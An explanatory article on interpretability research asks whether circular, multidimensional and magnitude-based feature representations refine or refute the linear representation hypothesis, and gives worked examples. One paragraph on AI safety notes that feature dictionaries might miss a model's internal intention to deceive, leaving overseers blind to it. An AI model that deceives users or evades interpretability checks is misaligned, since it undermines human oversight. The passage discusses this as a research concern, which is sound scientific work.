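# Circular, multidimensional and magnitude-based representations: do they refine or refute the idea of features as directions?

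## What it means for a network to represent a concept as a direction

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, and each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", has its own direction in that space, and the distance of a point along that direction gives the strength of the concept. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute, relies on this assumption. Since 2024, researchers have described cases that seem not to fit it. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, some features do not split into one-dimensional parts, and certain small recurrent networks encode the position of a token (a word or piece of a word) in the size of a vector. Whether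 these cases refute the hypothesis or only require a more careful statement of it depends a good deal on how one interprets it.

The idea goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers, or vectors, that a network learns for individual words. In some of them, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lands close to the vector for "queen", which suggests a direction for gender. Such analogies work less consistently than this famous example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one set of embeddings, GloVe, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. They also found that the number of new papers using the hypothesis by name rose from two in 2022 to 447 in 2025.

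### Activation vectors, layers and features

A neural network computes in steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list of numbers at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation vector, and the space of all such vectors is called activation space.

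In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each position in the text has a residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to. A layer could write a concept into this stream in any format that later layers can decode, so adding layers' outputs together does not imply that concepts add up too.

A feature, in the broad sense, is a property of the input that the network represents. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text. The number might indicate whether the text is a question or how positive its sentiment is. This definition gives each feature only one number per text, and part of the dispute is whether that is always enough.

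### How researchers read and change activations

A linear probe, the simplest tool for reading activations, multiplies each entry of an activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train the weights so that the sum predicts some property of the input. Geometrically, the probe measures how far the activation vector lies along one direction. Its accuracy can depend on how researchers define the property. Lee and colleagues describe probes on a small model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. Someone who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the model stored the board non-linearly.

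A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing an activation vector during a run and checking whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. For example, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased the activation along it, the model started writing about the bridge.

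Principal component analysis is used mostly for visualization. It finds the direction in which a set of activation vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary next most, and so on. Plotting two of these components gives a two-dimensional view of a space with thousands of dimensions. The view depends on how distance is measured, since stretching one axis can change which direction has the most variation. It can also hide structure. Chris Olah warned in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a clean curve in the early components may lead people to dismiss the other components as noise when they are essential to the shape.

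A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. Superposition is the use of such directions to store more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated it in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

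Superposition causes interference between features. If five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A negative offset followed by a ReLU can filter out these small false readings if few features are present at once.

Superposition makes it hard to find the directions, because they no longer line up with individual neurons. Sparse autoencoders are the standard answer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give, an encoder matrix E turns the activation vector **x** into a long list of coefficients, ReLU sets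 the negative ones to zero, and a decoder matrix D adds up the matching dictionary vectors. Training minimises

‖**x** − D·ReLU(E**x**)‖² + λ·(number of non-zero coefficients),

that is, the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for every dictionary vector in use. (In practice a smoother penalty replaces the count.) The design builds in the assumption under dispute: each dictionary entry is one direction with one coefficient, so the method returns a list of directions whatever the format of the underlying feature.

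### One hypothesis, two claims

Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if features correspond to directions in activation space. Each feature *i* has a direction W*ᵢ*, and when several features are present with values *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the activation vector is

*x*₁W₁ + *x*₂W₂ + …

The formula covers only the step from features to activation vector. The network almost certainly uses a non-linear process to work out from the raw text that a feature is present. They expected networks to store features linearly mainly because networks consist largely of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. They allowed that non-linear codes are possible over several layers, but their intuition was that such codes are generally inefficient.

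Two years later Olah, who co-wrote that definition, wrote that it conflates two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional, meaning each has a single direction and a single number. The other is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning they combine by addition and their intensity is represented by scaling.

A two-dimensional example shows both properties. Suppose a network represents "about dogs" by the vector (1, 0) and "in French" by (0.6, 0.8).

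- *Composition as addition*: features that are present together contribute the sum of their vectors. A French text about dogs, with both features at strength 1, gives (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8).
- *Intensity as scaling*: a longer vector means more of the same feature. Text that is twice as strongly French gives (1.2, 1.6), which points the same way as before.

Addition would fail if the French text about dogs were at an unrelated point such as (−3, 1), and scaling would fail if (1.2, 1.6) represented German.

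Linear probes can separate the two features in the example even though their vectors are not perpendicular. If "dogs" has strength 1 and "French" has strength 2, the activation is (2.2, 1.6). A probe with weights (1, −0.75) returns 2.2 − 1.2 = 1, the strength of "dogs", and a probe with weights (0, 1.25) returns 2, the strength of "French". Each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's vector, so that feature does not affect its output. Garg and colleagues use this kind of case to distinguish linear representation (activations are weighted sums) from linear accessibility (a linear probe can recover the weights). Linear accessibility requires more dimensions. If at most *k* of *m* features are present at once, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions suffice when any decoding method is allowed, while linear probes need roughly *k*² log *m*. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially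 with the number of dimensions, so the hypothesis still allows extensive superposition.

Olah considered mathematical linearity the more fundamental of the two claims. He argued that most interpretability work could adapt with little change if some features turned out to have several dimensions, whereas a failure of linearity would reopen basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights. The importance of a counterexample therefore depends greatly on which claim it contradicts.

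### A circle and a code that uses length

In a simple example, the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle in the first two dimensions of a three-dimensional space, with Monday at (1, 0, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78, 0) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78, 0). The third dimension records whether the sentence is a question. No single direction fully captures the day. Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along the first axis, and projecting the circle onto any other line also loses the order of the week. Representing the day takes a plane, so the claim that features are one-dimensional is false for this feature.

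The representation is still linear when the days of the week lie on a circle. A question about Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78, 1), the sum of the Tuesday vector (0.62, 0.78, 0) and the question vector (0, 0, 1). Doubling the Tuesday vector gives (1.24, 1.56, 0), which lies at the same angle and so still represents Tuesday. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

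*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) raises a complication. Suppose we insist on one-dimensional features and treat the circle's first coordinate, the cosine of the day's angle, as one of them. Doubling its value for Tuesday gives 1.24, which is not the cosine of any angle, and doubling a smaller cosine would give the cosine of a different angle. Neither result is a stronger version of the original value. So the circle may violate intensity as scaling if each axis is treated as a separate feature, although it obeys it when the plane is treated as a single unit.

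The other counterexample concerns order, which vector addition does not preserve. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector gives the same result for a duck on a capybara as for a capybara on a duck. A network that has to remember a sequence therefore needs another way to encode order. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found that small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time into a single running vector, can use vector length to do this.

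Let token A have the vector (1, 0) and token B the vector (0, 1), and let the network store the first token at full size and the second at a tenth of it. The sequence AB becomes (1, 0.1), BA becomes (0.1, 1), AA becomes (1.1, 0) and BB becomes (0, 1.1). The contributions still add up, but scaling no longer represents intensity, because shrinking the vector for A to a tenth moves A from first place to second instead of making it fainter. Linear reading also fails for the second token. All four points lie on one straight line, in the order AA, AB, BA, BB. A linear probe can find the first token by cutting the line in the middle, but no single cut recovers the second, because sequences that end in A alternate with those that end in B. To read the second token, one has to identify the large contribution, subtract it and look at what remains. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations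 because of this layered structure.

### Strong and weak forms

How much a counterexample weakens the hypothesis also depends on how many features the hypothesis covers. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form, in which some or many features are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. He judged the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, since finding many features that are directions is little evidence about the features nobody has found.

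Lee and colleagues state the strong form without the qualifier, as the claim that *all* features are directions. One genuine counterexample, even in a tiny network, is enough to refute that version. Smith's version allows rare exceptions, so testing it requires knowing how common they are in the models people care about. Hardly any result could count against the weak form. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only once it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the data. Many of the papers in their survey assume the hypothesis without testing it, to justify probes, sparse autoencoders or interventions.

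### Why the unit matters for AI safety

Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features would help to show that the model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users, and would help to catch dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Smith objected that if the strong form is false, it is not at all clear that listing all features and checking each for safety is a good strategy. Olah noted that a dictionary of 13 million features still seemed to miss at least a hundred times as many, because they are so rare. A larger dictionary may capture more of these, but it may not help with information in a format other than single directions, which Wattenberg and Viégas count among the "dark matter" that a search for meaningful vectors can miss. An overseer who checks every entry could then find nothing alarming in a model that does represent, say, an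 intention to deceive.

### Four views of the counterexamples

Researchers draw different conclusions from these cases. Engels and colleagues, like Olah, would let a feature have two or more dimensions where needed and keep the idea that features add together. Others would keep the single direction as the unit, arguing that a circle can arise from many one-dimensional features whose arrangement reflects which concepts occur together in the data. A third group seeks to find and describe the representation manifold, the curve or surface on which a concept's values lie. Csordás and colleagues depart furthest from the idea of features as directions, arguing that researchers will miss some mechanisms if they look only for linear features.

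## The case for enlarging the feature: circles of days and months

The smallest change that would accommodate the circles is to let a feature have two or more dimensions and leave addition and scaling unchanged. Engels and colleagues developed this view in detail and searched two language models for examples. Olah then considered which shapes such a feature can take and remain linear.

The view needs some restriction, because otherwise no measurement could prove it wrong. Someone could treat the whole activation vector as a single feature with thousands of dimensions. Two unrelated one-dimensional features also span a plane, so "about dogs" and "in French" could count as one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for a criterion that separates such planes from planes that represent a single concept.

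### Reducible and irreducible features

They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some inputs, and the feature is active only on those inputs. A weekday feature, for example, would be active on tokens that refer to a day and give each one two coordinates.

A feature is *reducible* if one can rotate and shift its coordinates and then split them into two groups, **a** and **b**, so that at least one of these conditions holds over the inputs on which it is active:

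- *Separable*: **a** and **b** are statistically independent, so that p(**a**, **b**) = p(**a**)·p(**b**). Knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Latitude and longitude are the standard example. They occur together whenever a text mentions a place, but they are two facts about it.
- *Mixture*: the distribution is a sum of two parts that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. In symbols, p(**a**, **b**) = w·p(**a**)·δ(**b**) + (1 − w)·q(**a**, **b**), with w between 0 and 1. In a share w of cases **b** is exactly zero and only **a** varies (δ is a distribution with all its probability at zero). The remaining cases, with distribution q, lie elsewhere. A set of languages with one direction each is a mixture, since a token in French uses the French direction and leaves the others at zero.

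A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes either condition true. Rotation matters because a network's features need not line up with the axes a researcher uses. For example, if a tilted, elongated cloud of points has a normal distribution, its two coordinates depend on each other. Turning the axes to follow the cloud's long and short sides makes them independent, so the cloud is separable.

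These conditions concern the statistics of the activations, not what the network does with them. Engels and colleagues also considered a functional definition, in which a subspace represents something if copying its contents from one prompt to another makes the model answer as it would have answered the first prompt. The subspace is reducible if its parts can function separately. They set this definition aside because it requires a chosen set of prompts, and they wanted to search a model without deciding in advance what to look for. In separate experiments, they did intervene on the circles to test whether the models use them. A drawback of the statistical definition is that its result depends on the data as well as the network. Even latitude and longitude are not quite independent in real text, because the places people write about are concentrated on a few continents.

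### Two scores in place of a yes or no

Exact independence almost never occurs in measured activations, and neither do exact zeros. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced each condition with a score.

The *separability index* is the smallest amount of information that the two groups of coordinates share, whichever way one turns the axes:

S(**f**) = min I(**a**; **b**), taken over all rotations.

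Here I(**a**; **b**) is the mutual information, the number of bits one learns about **b** from **a**. A score near zero means some rotation splits the feature into nearly independent parts.

The *ε-mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit into a thin slice of the space:

M_ε(**f**) = max P( |**v**·**f** + c| < ε·√E[(**v**·**f** + c)²] ), taken over all vectors **v** and numbers c.

In two dimensions, **v** and c define a straight line, and the index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around any such line. The half-width of the band is ε times the root-mean-square distance of the points from the line. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1 when they ranked features. A high score means that many of the points barely vary in one direction, as in a mixture. An irreducible feature should therefore have a low mixture index and a high separability index, although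 the name "separability index" may suggest the opposite.

### Seven points on a circle

Take the seven days as equally likely, evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and let the first axis pass through Monday. Tuesday and Sunday then share the first coordinate 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday share −0.22, and Thursday and Friday share −0.90. The first coordinate takes one value with probability 1/7 and three values with probability 2/7 each, so its entropy, the information needed to specify it, is

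(1/7)·log₂ 7 + 3·(2/7)·log₂(7/2) ≈ 0.40 + 1.55 = 1.95 bits.

The second coordinate is different for every day, so anyone who knows it also knows the day and the first coordinate. The two coordinates therefore share the full 1.95 bits.

No other rotation lowers the shared information further. If no two days have the same coordinate on either axis, each coordinate identifies the day by itself, and the shared information rises to log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. Two days have the same coordinate only when the axis is one of the heptagon's lines of symmetry. No two of those lines are at right angles, so this can happen on only one axis at a time. The separability index is therefore 1.95 bits, far from zero, and the circle is not separable.

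The mixture index for seven days on a circle is low, at 2/7 or about 0.29, because the band can contain at most two of the seven points. The narrowest strip that contains three days is 0.38 wide, and with ε at 0.1 the band is always narrower than 0.25. The index is higher when each option has its own direction. In a three-way one-hot code, the points form a triangle, and a band along one side contains two of the three. If seven days each had an independent direction, a thin slab would contain six of the seven, or 0.86, so the index distinguishes this arrangement from a circle.

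The exact definition, taken literally, gives a different result. If we draw a line through Monday and Tuesday, and rotate and shift the coordinates so that **b** is the distance from that line, then **b** is zero in two-sevenths of cases and nonzero for the other five days. This has the form of a mixture, with w = 2/7. A line through Monday alone would also work, with w = 1/7. The same argument applies to any feature that takes a finite number of exact values, so no such feature is irreducible under the exact definition. A continuous circle is irreducible, because a straight line crosses it at no more than two points, which together have zero probability.

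The weekday circle therefore counts as irreducible by the softened index, on which 0.29 is low and 0.86 is high. Engels and colleagues accept that this index turns a sharp distinction into a matter of degree, and that where to draw the line may be subjective. The exact definition could not have settled a case with measured data anyway, because real activations for "Tuesday" are spread out rather than all falling on one point.

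They also tested the scores on artificial clouds of points, and the results show why both are needed. To find the separability index, they rotated each cloud to 1,000 angles, sorted its points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle and calculated the mutual information between the coordinates. The best band contained 64% of one cloud, which they judged a likely mixture, and 18% of another, which also had a high separability index. The best band contained 8% of a third cloud, but they classed that cloud as separable because the mutual information fell below half a bit at some angle.

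### The superposition hypothesis, revised

In the original form of superposition, an activation vector is a sum of many feature vectors, each multiplied by one number. Engels and colleagues replace the number with a short list and the vector with a matrix:

**x** = V₁**f**₁ + V₂**f**₂ + V₃**f**₃ + …

Each **f**ᵢ holds the coordinates of one feature, and the columns of Vᵢ span the line, plane or larger subspace in which the network stores that feature. There are many more features than dimensions, and each feature is inactive on most inputs, low-dimensional and irreducible. Different features occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, meaning no unit vector in one has a dot product above some small δ with any unit vector in another. If every feature has one dimension, the formula reduces to the old one.

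Features with more dimensions take up more room. If the vectors spanning one plane overlap with those spanning another by at most 0.01, combinations of them can still overlap by about 0.02. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of features that fit can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions *d*. But in their lower bound, the exponent is proportional to *d* divided by the square of the largest feature's dimension, so it falls to a quarter when features go from one dimension to two. Their upper bound is far higher, and the true number could be anywhere between the two. If it is close to the lower bound, a network could fit many more features by giving each one as few dimensions as possible.

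One argument for enlarging the feature is that the larger unit explains the order of the days. In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel (2024) imagines one researcher giving another a complete list of one-dimensional features, with a description of each and the texts on which it is active. The second researcher then builds a substitute activation space by giving each feature a random vector. The substitute has a vector for every day, but Tuesday is no longer between Monday and Wednesday. Ordinary superposition treats overlaps between features as a side effect of crowding, so it doesn't explain why the days are in order. If the weekday is one two-dimensional feature, the order is part of the feature. Mendel did not commit to this solution and thought that an entirely new theory might be needed. A commenter pointed out that a full table of the similarities between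 vectors would fix their arrangement, apart from an overall rotation. A one-dimensional account could therefore recover the order by adding the table, but it would then have to explain why the vectors have those similarities.

### Finding planes with a tool that returns directions

Engels and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to find planes, even though these autoencoders produce single directions. Their method depends on how an autoencoder's dictionary of directions represents a circle, which they tested by training small autoencoders on points from one. With two dictionary vectors, the autoencoder had to use both for every point. With ten, it spread them around the circle and used only a few at a time. Training penalises every vector in use, so a dictionary with more vectors than it needs tends to cover a circle with many closely spaced vectors, each representing a short arc. A group of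 similar dictionary vectors may therefore come from one larger feature.

The search follows from this:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations.
2. Compare the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and sort similar vectors into clusters.
3. For each cluster, select the activations that use at least one of its vectors, and reconstruct them from that cluster alone, with every other coefficient set to zero.
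4. Apply principal component analysis to the reconstructions, compute the two indices and inspect the plots.

The third step matters most because an activation vector for the word "Tuesday" also contains information about grammar, topic and much else, which the restricted reconstruction removes. A commenter under Mendel's post who rechecked the GPT-2 example could recover the order of the days from the dictionary vectors alone, but found the order much less obvious there than in the reconstructed activations. The individual weekday vectors also tended to respond to several days with different strengths, as expected if each vector covers an arc.

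As a check, Engels and colleagues made artificial data in ten dimensions from two circles in perpendicular planes, then trained an autoencoder with 64 dictionary vectors. Clustering the vectors into two groups recovered both circles almost exactly. On real models, the choice of similarity measure mattered. One of the researchers reported in a comment on Mendel's post that they had also tried grouping vectors by how often they were active together and found no interesting clusters.

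### Days, months and years

Engels and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that is tiny by current standards. They sorted a published dictionary of about 25,000 vectors for its seventh layer into 1,000 clusters and looked at plots of the 500 clusters whose vectors were most alike. In three of these clusters, the points formed circles with the values in order, one for the days of the week, one for the months of the year and one for the years of the twentieth century.

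They had picked these clusters by eye, so they checked whether the indices would pick them too. The indices apply to two-dimensional views, so they scored each cluster on principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, and averaged the results. They ranked all 1,000 clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of reading notes on this and related work, most GPT-2 clusters had separability scores below 0.2 and mixture scores above 0.4, so by these measures the typical cluster splits easily.

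Those ranks, for three clusters chosen in advance by eye, are good evidence that the scores track something real. The ranking is less useful for discovery, because a researcher reading down the list would meet eight other clusters before the first circle. The order also depends on how the scores are combined. When Engels and colleagues instead sorted the clusters by each index separately and scored each cluster by its better position in the two lists, days came 8th and years 12th, but months dropped to 105th.

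In the weekday cluster, the direction with the most variation was a kind of intensity. The circle showed up best in the second and third components, and its radius grew with the intensity. Engels and colleagues suggested that the best description may therefore be a cone, in which tokens that are strongly about a weekday lie on a wide ring and fainter ones lie on a narrow ring near the tip. Curved coordinates could split the cone into how strongly a token is about a weekday and which weekday it is. But the definition Engels and colleagues use permits only rotations and shifts, so under it the cone can't be split this way.

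They repeated the search on Mistral 7B, a larger open model, using a dictionary of 65,536 vectors that they had trained on its eighth layer. Spectral clustering, which they had used for GPT-2, was impractical for a dictionary this large. Instead, they linked each vector to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected roughly 2,000. Circles for days and months appeared again, now with tokens for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and tokens for "winter" between December and January. A circle for weekdays still appeared under moderate changes to the similarity threshold, but setting it too low merged everything into one cluster and setting it too high left every vector in its own.

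### Why so few?

Engels and colleagues were puzzled to find nothing else in the Mistral clusters that was both interesting and clearly irreducible. Thousands of plots had revealed a handful of circles, all related to the calendar. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, whether the clustering missed them, or whether they had failed to interpret genuine examples among the high-scoring clusters.

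The search may have been biased toward circles. Mendel thought that people had noticed them because they already knew that small networks use circles for modular addition, in which counting starts again after a fixed number, as on a clock. A reader of his post added that two-dimensional slices can mislead anyone looking for shapes with more dimensions, since a four-dimensional cube could look like a circle from certain angles. Another reader wasn't surprised that circles keep appearing, because a circle is essentially the only non-trivial way to represent addition that wraps around.

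A later experiment suggests that clustering dictionary vectors by similarity could miss some features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on artificial shapes. On a plain circle, they confirmed that the dictionary kept adding vectors, up to several dozen, with a small gain in the training objective each time. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the gains soon stopped and the dictionary no longer covered the shape with closely spaced vectors. A feature that varies in intensity also varies in distance from the centre. If real features resemble this second case, a dictionary may describe many of them with a few vectors that point in quite different directions, and clustering by similarity would not group those vectors. This does not always happen, because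 the GPT-2 weekday cluster varied in radius and the clustering still found it.

The search also covered only two models, both small even by 2024 standards, and the clustering results come from one layer of each. It shows that irreducible features exist, at least in the softened sense, but gives little evidence of how common they are. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls curved geometry in neural representations "abundant".

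### Olah's reply: linearity is the deeper claim

Olah responded in Anthropic's July 2024 notes, which distinguished the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly. He saw the circles more as an overdue reminder than as a refutation. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, he and his co-authors had promised an appendix on how their definition would extend to multidimensional features, but never published it.

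He proposed keeping the two rules of linearity and letting them restrict the shapes that a feature can take. Composition as addition requires that other features can be added without confusion, and a subspace nearly perpendicular to theirs is enough to ensure this. Intensity as scaling is more restrictive. Each point on the shape has to define a *ray*, a half-line from zero (or from a fixed offset), along which the meaning stays the same and only the strength changes. Moving from one meaning to another therefore has to change the angle.

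The enlarged hypothesis still rules out some representations. A network that stored the years of a century on a flat spiral, with one turn per decade, would violate it, because 1925 and 1935 would lie on the same ray and increasing the strength of 1925 would turn it into 1935. A code with Monday at distance 1 along some direction and Tuesday at distance 2 would fail for the same reason. A cone whose rings all shrink towards one tip satisfies the hypothesis, and Engels and colleagues described roughly this shape in GPT-2. The match is encouraging, although they offered the cone as a tentative reading of their plots.

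Older evidence for linear representations is also compatible with multidimensional features, because these features are made up of rays. Much of that evidence comes from linear probes, such as those that read an Othello board, and from experiments in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a vector. Olah argued that these results support mathematical linearity rather than one direction per feature, which is how people usually describe them. A probe for one fixed property, such as "this is Tuesday", follows the ray for Tuesday and works just as well if that ray belongs to a larger feature. One can think of a multidimensional feature as a continuous, infinite collection of one-dimensional features, but no ray in it has a special status, so a list of directions would never be complete.

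### Can a network read one day at a time?

Olah was less sure whether to add a third rule, that a linear function should be able to recover a feature's strength with little noise. Garg and colleagues later made a similar property, linear accessibility, a separate part of their framework. Widely separated one-dimensional features meet this condition almost automatically, but neighbouring points on a curve do not, because they have nearly the same direction.

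On the weekday circle, a probe that points at Monday returns 1 for Monday and 0.62 for Tuesday when both have strength 1. Subtracting 0.8 and applying ReLU removes the Tuesday response, but at strength 2 Tuesday gives 1.24 and gets through. Tuesday will pass any fixed threshold if its strength is high enough.

A cone's extra coordinate for intensity solves this. Let Monday at strength r be (r, 0, r) and Tuesday be (0.62r, 0.78r, r). A probe with weights (1, 0, −0.8) returns 0.2r for Monday, −0.18r for Tuesday, and negative values for the other five days. Because the threshold grows with the signal, a ReLU passes only Monday, however strong or faint the feature is. The next layer can therefore do more with a cone than with a flat circle, even though both represent the same seven days.

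With more values, the margins become tiny. If all 365 days of the year lay on one circle, neighbouring days would have a cosine similarity above 0.999. Olah suspected that networks bend such curves through additional dimensions so that nearby values are further apart than they would be on a circle, and so he warned against dismissing the later principal components as noise. If he is right, a feature whose values form a simple loop may occupy considerably more than two dimensions, and searches that look only at planes would capture just part of it.

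### How much would have to change?

Olah thought interpretability work might even become easier if features could have several dimensions. The search for circles partly supports him, since Engels and colleagues used ordinary sparse autoencoders and then added a clustering step. But they questioned whether individual dictionary vectors are still the right units for explaining a model's computations. If seven or more vectors jointly describe the weekday, an analysis that follows each one separately will list many small effects even though there is only one variable.

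Curved features may also reduce the number of features a dictionary covers. Michaud and colleagues model training as dividing a dictionary's N vectors among the features. If every feature were a single direction, each would need only one vector, and a larger dictionary would reach rarer features. But a curved feature can keep taking up vectors for small gains, and when it is common, those gains may be larger than the gain from covering a rare feature for the first time.

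Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature falls as *i*^−(1+α), and the error on a feature that has *n* vectors falls as *n*^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a dictionary 100 times as large finds about 40 times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common curved feature used so many vectors that a dictionary of 100 million vectors found only 3 million features.

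Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real autoencoders are in this situation, because nobody has measured the true frequencies of features or the shapes of most of them. Their experiment with varying radius suggests that the problem may not arise, since those shapes soon stopped absorbing vectors. That would be a slight drawback for the clustering method, which works best when a dictionary covers a shape densely. Dense coverage makes a circle easy to find, but it wastes space that rarer features could have used.

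### A change of title

Engels and colleagues released their paper in May 2024 as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, then retitled it *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* for the ICLR 2025 conference. By adding the word, they conceded Olah's distinction. The paper's discussion section describes the result as a refinement of the one-dimensional hypothesis. By 2025, Michaud, a coauthor, and his colleagues at Goodfire had based a model on the "multi-dimensional linear representation hypothesis" and cited *Toy Models of Superposition* in support of it, although the same position had looked like a challenge to that paper in 2024.

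This agreement is mostly about what to call linear, and it leaves open whether the plane is the natural unit. Olah thought that any multidimensional feature could probably also be described as a set of one-dimensional features that occur together. He would lean towards treating the multidimensional feature as the unit if the points between the known values turned out to be meaningful, for instance if midnight on Tuesday lay between Tuesday and Wednesday on the circle. Otherwise the weekday circle might be several ordinary features, and researchers would need to explain why the network arranged them in a ring.

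## The case for keeping single directions as the unit

A network may arrange separate weekday features in a ring because of how often words appear near each other in ordinary text. Two papers from 2026 derive such rings from these statistics without using multidimensional features. If they are right, a circle can be a pattern in how the network arranges one-dimensional features, and the single direction can remain the unit.

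### One question, one direction

The simplest argument for single directions is that one is usually enough to answer a fixed question. If the days of the week are the corners of a regular heptagon, a straight line can separate any corner from the rest, so one direction and a threshold can answer "is it Tuesday?" The same is true of "is it the weekend?", because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. Olah noted that someone who cares about only one such property never needs the whole circle.

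The case for treating each day as a separate feature is much stronger if the flat circle is only the most visible part of an arrangement with more dimensions. If the days lie on a perfectly flat circle, a straight line can separate only a run of consecutive days from the rest, so no direction in the plane distinguishes Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. Adding days together also gives misleading results. Monday at (1, 0) plus Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) gives (0.78, 0.97), which is 1.25 times the Tuesday vector, so a text about both Monday and Wednesday would look like a text that is strongly about Tuesday.

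The one-dimensional features could be the circle's two coordinates or the seven days. Olah asked whether a shape has a "privileged basis", meaning a set of one-dimensional features that describes it more naturally than any other set. The coordinates are a poor candidate because rotating both axes by any angle gives an equally good pair. The days are a better candidate because language has a word for each, and *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that weekday activations behave more like seven discrete states than like a continuous ring.

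The separability and mixture scores that Engels and colleagues used cannot distinguish a single two-dimensional feature with seven values from seven features with one vector each, of which exactly one is active at a time. Both produce the same seven points, and the scores depend only on the points.

### How a circle follows from distances

Word embeddings are a good place to see where a ring could come from, because they learn only from which words appear near each other. Training makes the dot product of two words' vectors approximate the strength of the association between the words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, measure this association as

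M*ᵢⱼ* = (P*ᵢⱼ* − P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ*) / ½(P*ᵢⱼ* + P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ*).

P*ᵢⱼ* is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* close together, and P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ* is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. The value is 0 for words that appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 for words that appear together three times as often as that.

Suppose that the association between two days depends only on the gap between them, with the values 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for gaps of 0 to 3 days. (No gap is larger, because four days ahead is also three days back.) Neighbouring days then appear together about 1.9 times as often as chance, and days three apart about 1.1 times. The Monday row of the 7-by-7 table of associations is

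1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6,

and each later row is the same list moved one place to the right.

To find vectors with these dot products, we look for the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns across the seven days that the table multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. Let θ be a day's angle on a circle, with steps of α = 360°/7, and try the pattern cos θ. The table replaces each day's value with a weighted sum of all seven values. The two days at gap *d* from a given day contribute

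cos(θ + *d*α) + cos(θ − *d*α) = 2 cos(*d*α) cos θ,

times their association. Every contribution is a multiple of cos θ, so the whole sum is too:

λ = 1 + 2(0.6 × 0.62 − 0.3 × 0.22 − 0.1 × 0.90) ≈ 1.43.

The pattern sin θ gives the same sum and hence the same eigenvalue. The other patterns go round the circle a different number of times per week:

| Pattern across the week | Eigenvalue | Size of the resulting coordinates |
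|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.00 | 0.65 |
| cos θ and sin θ | 1.43 (twice) | 0.64 |
| cos 2θ and sin 2θ | 0.32 (twice) | 0.30 |
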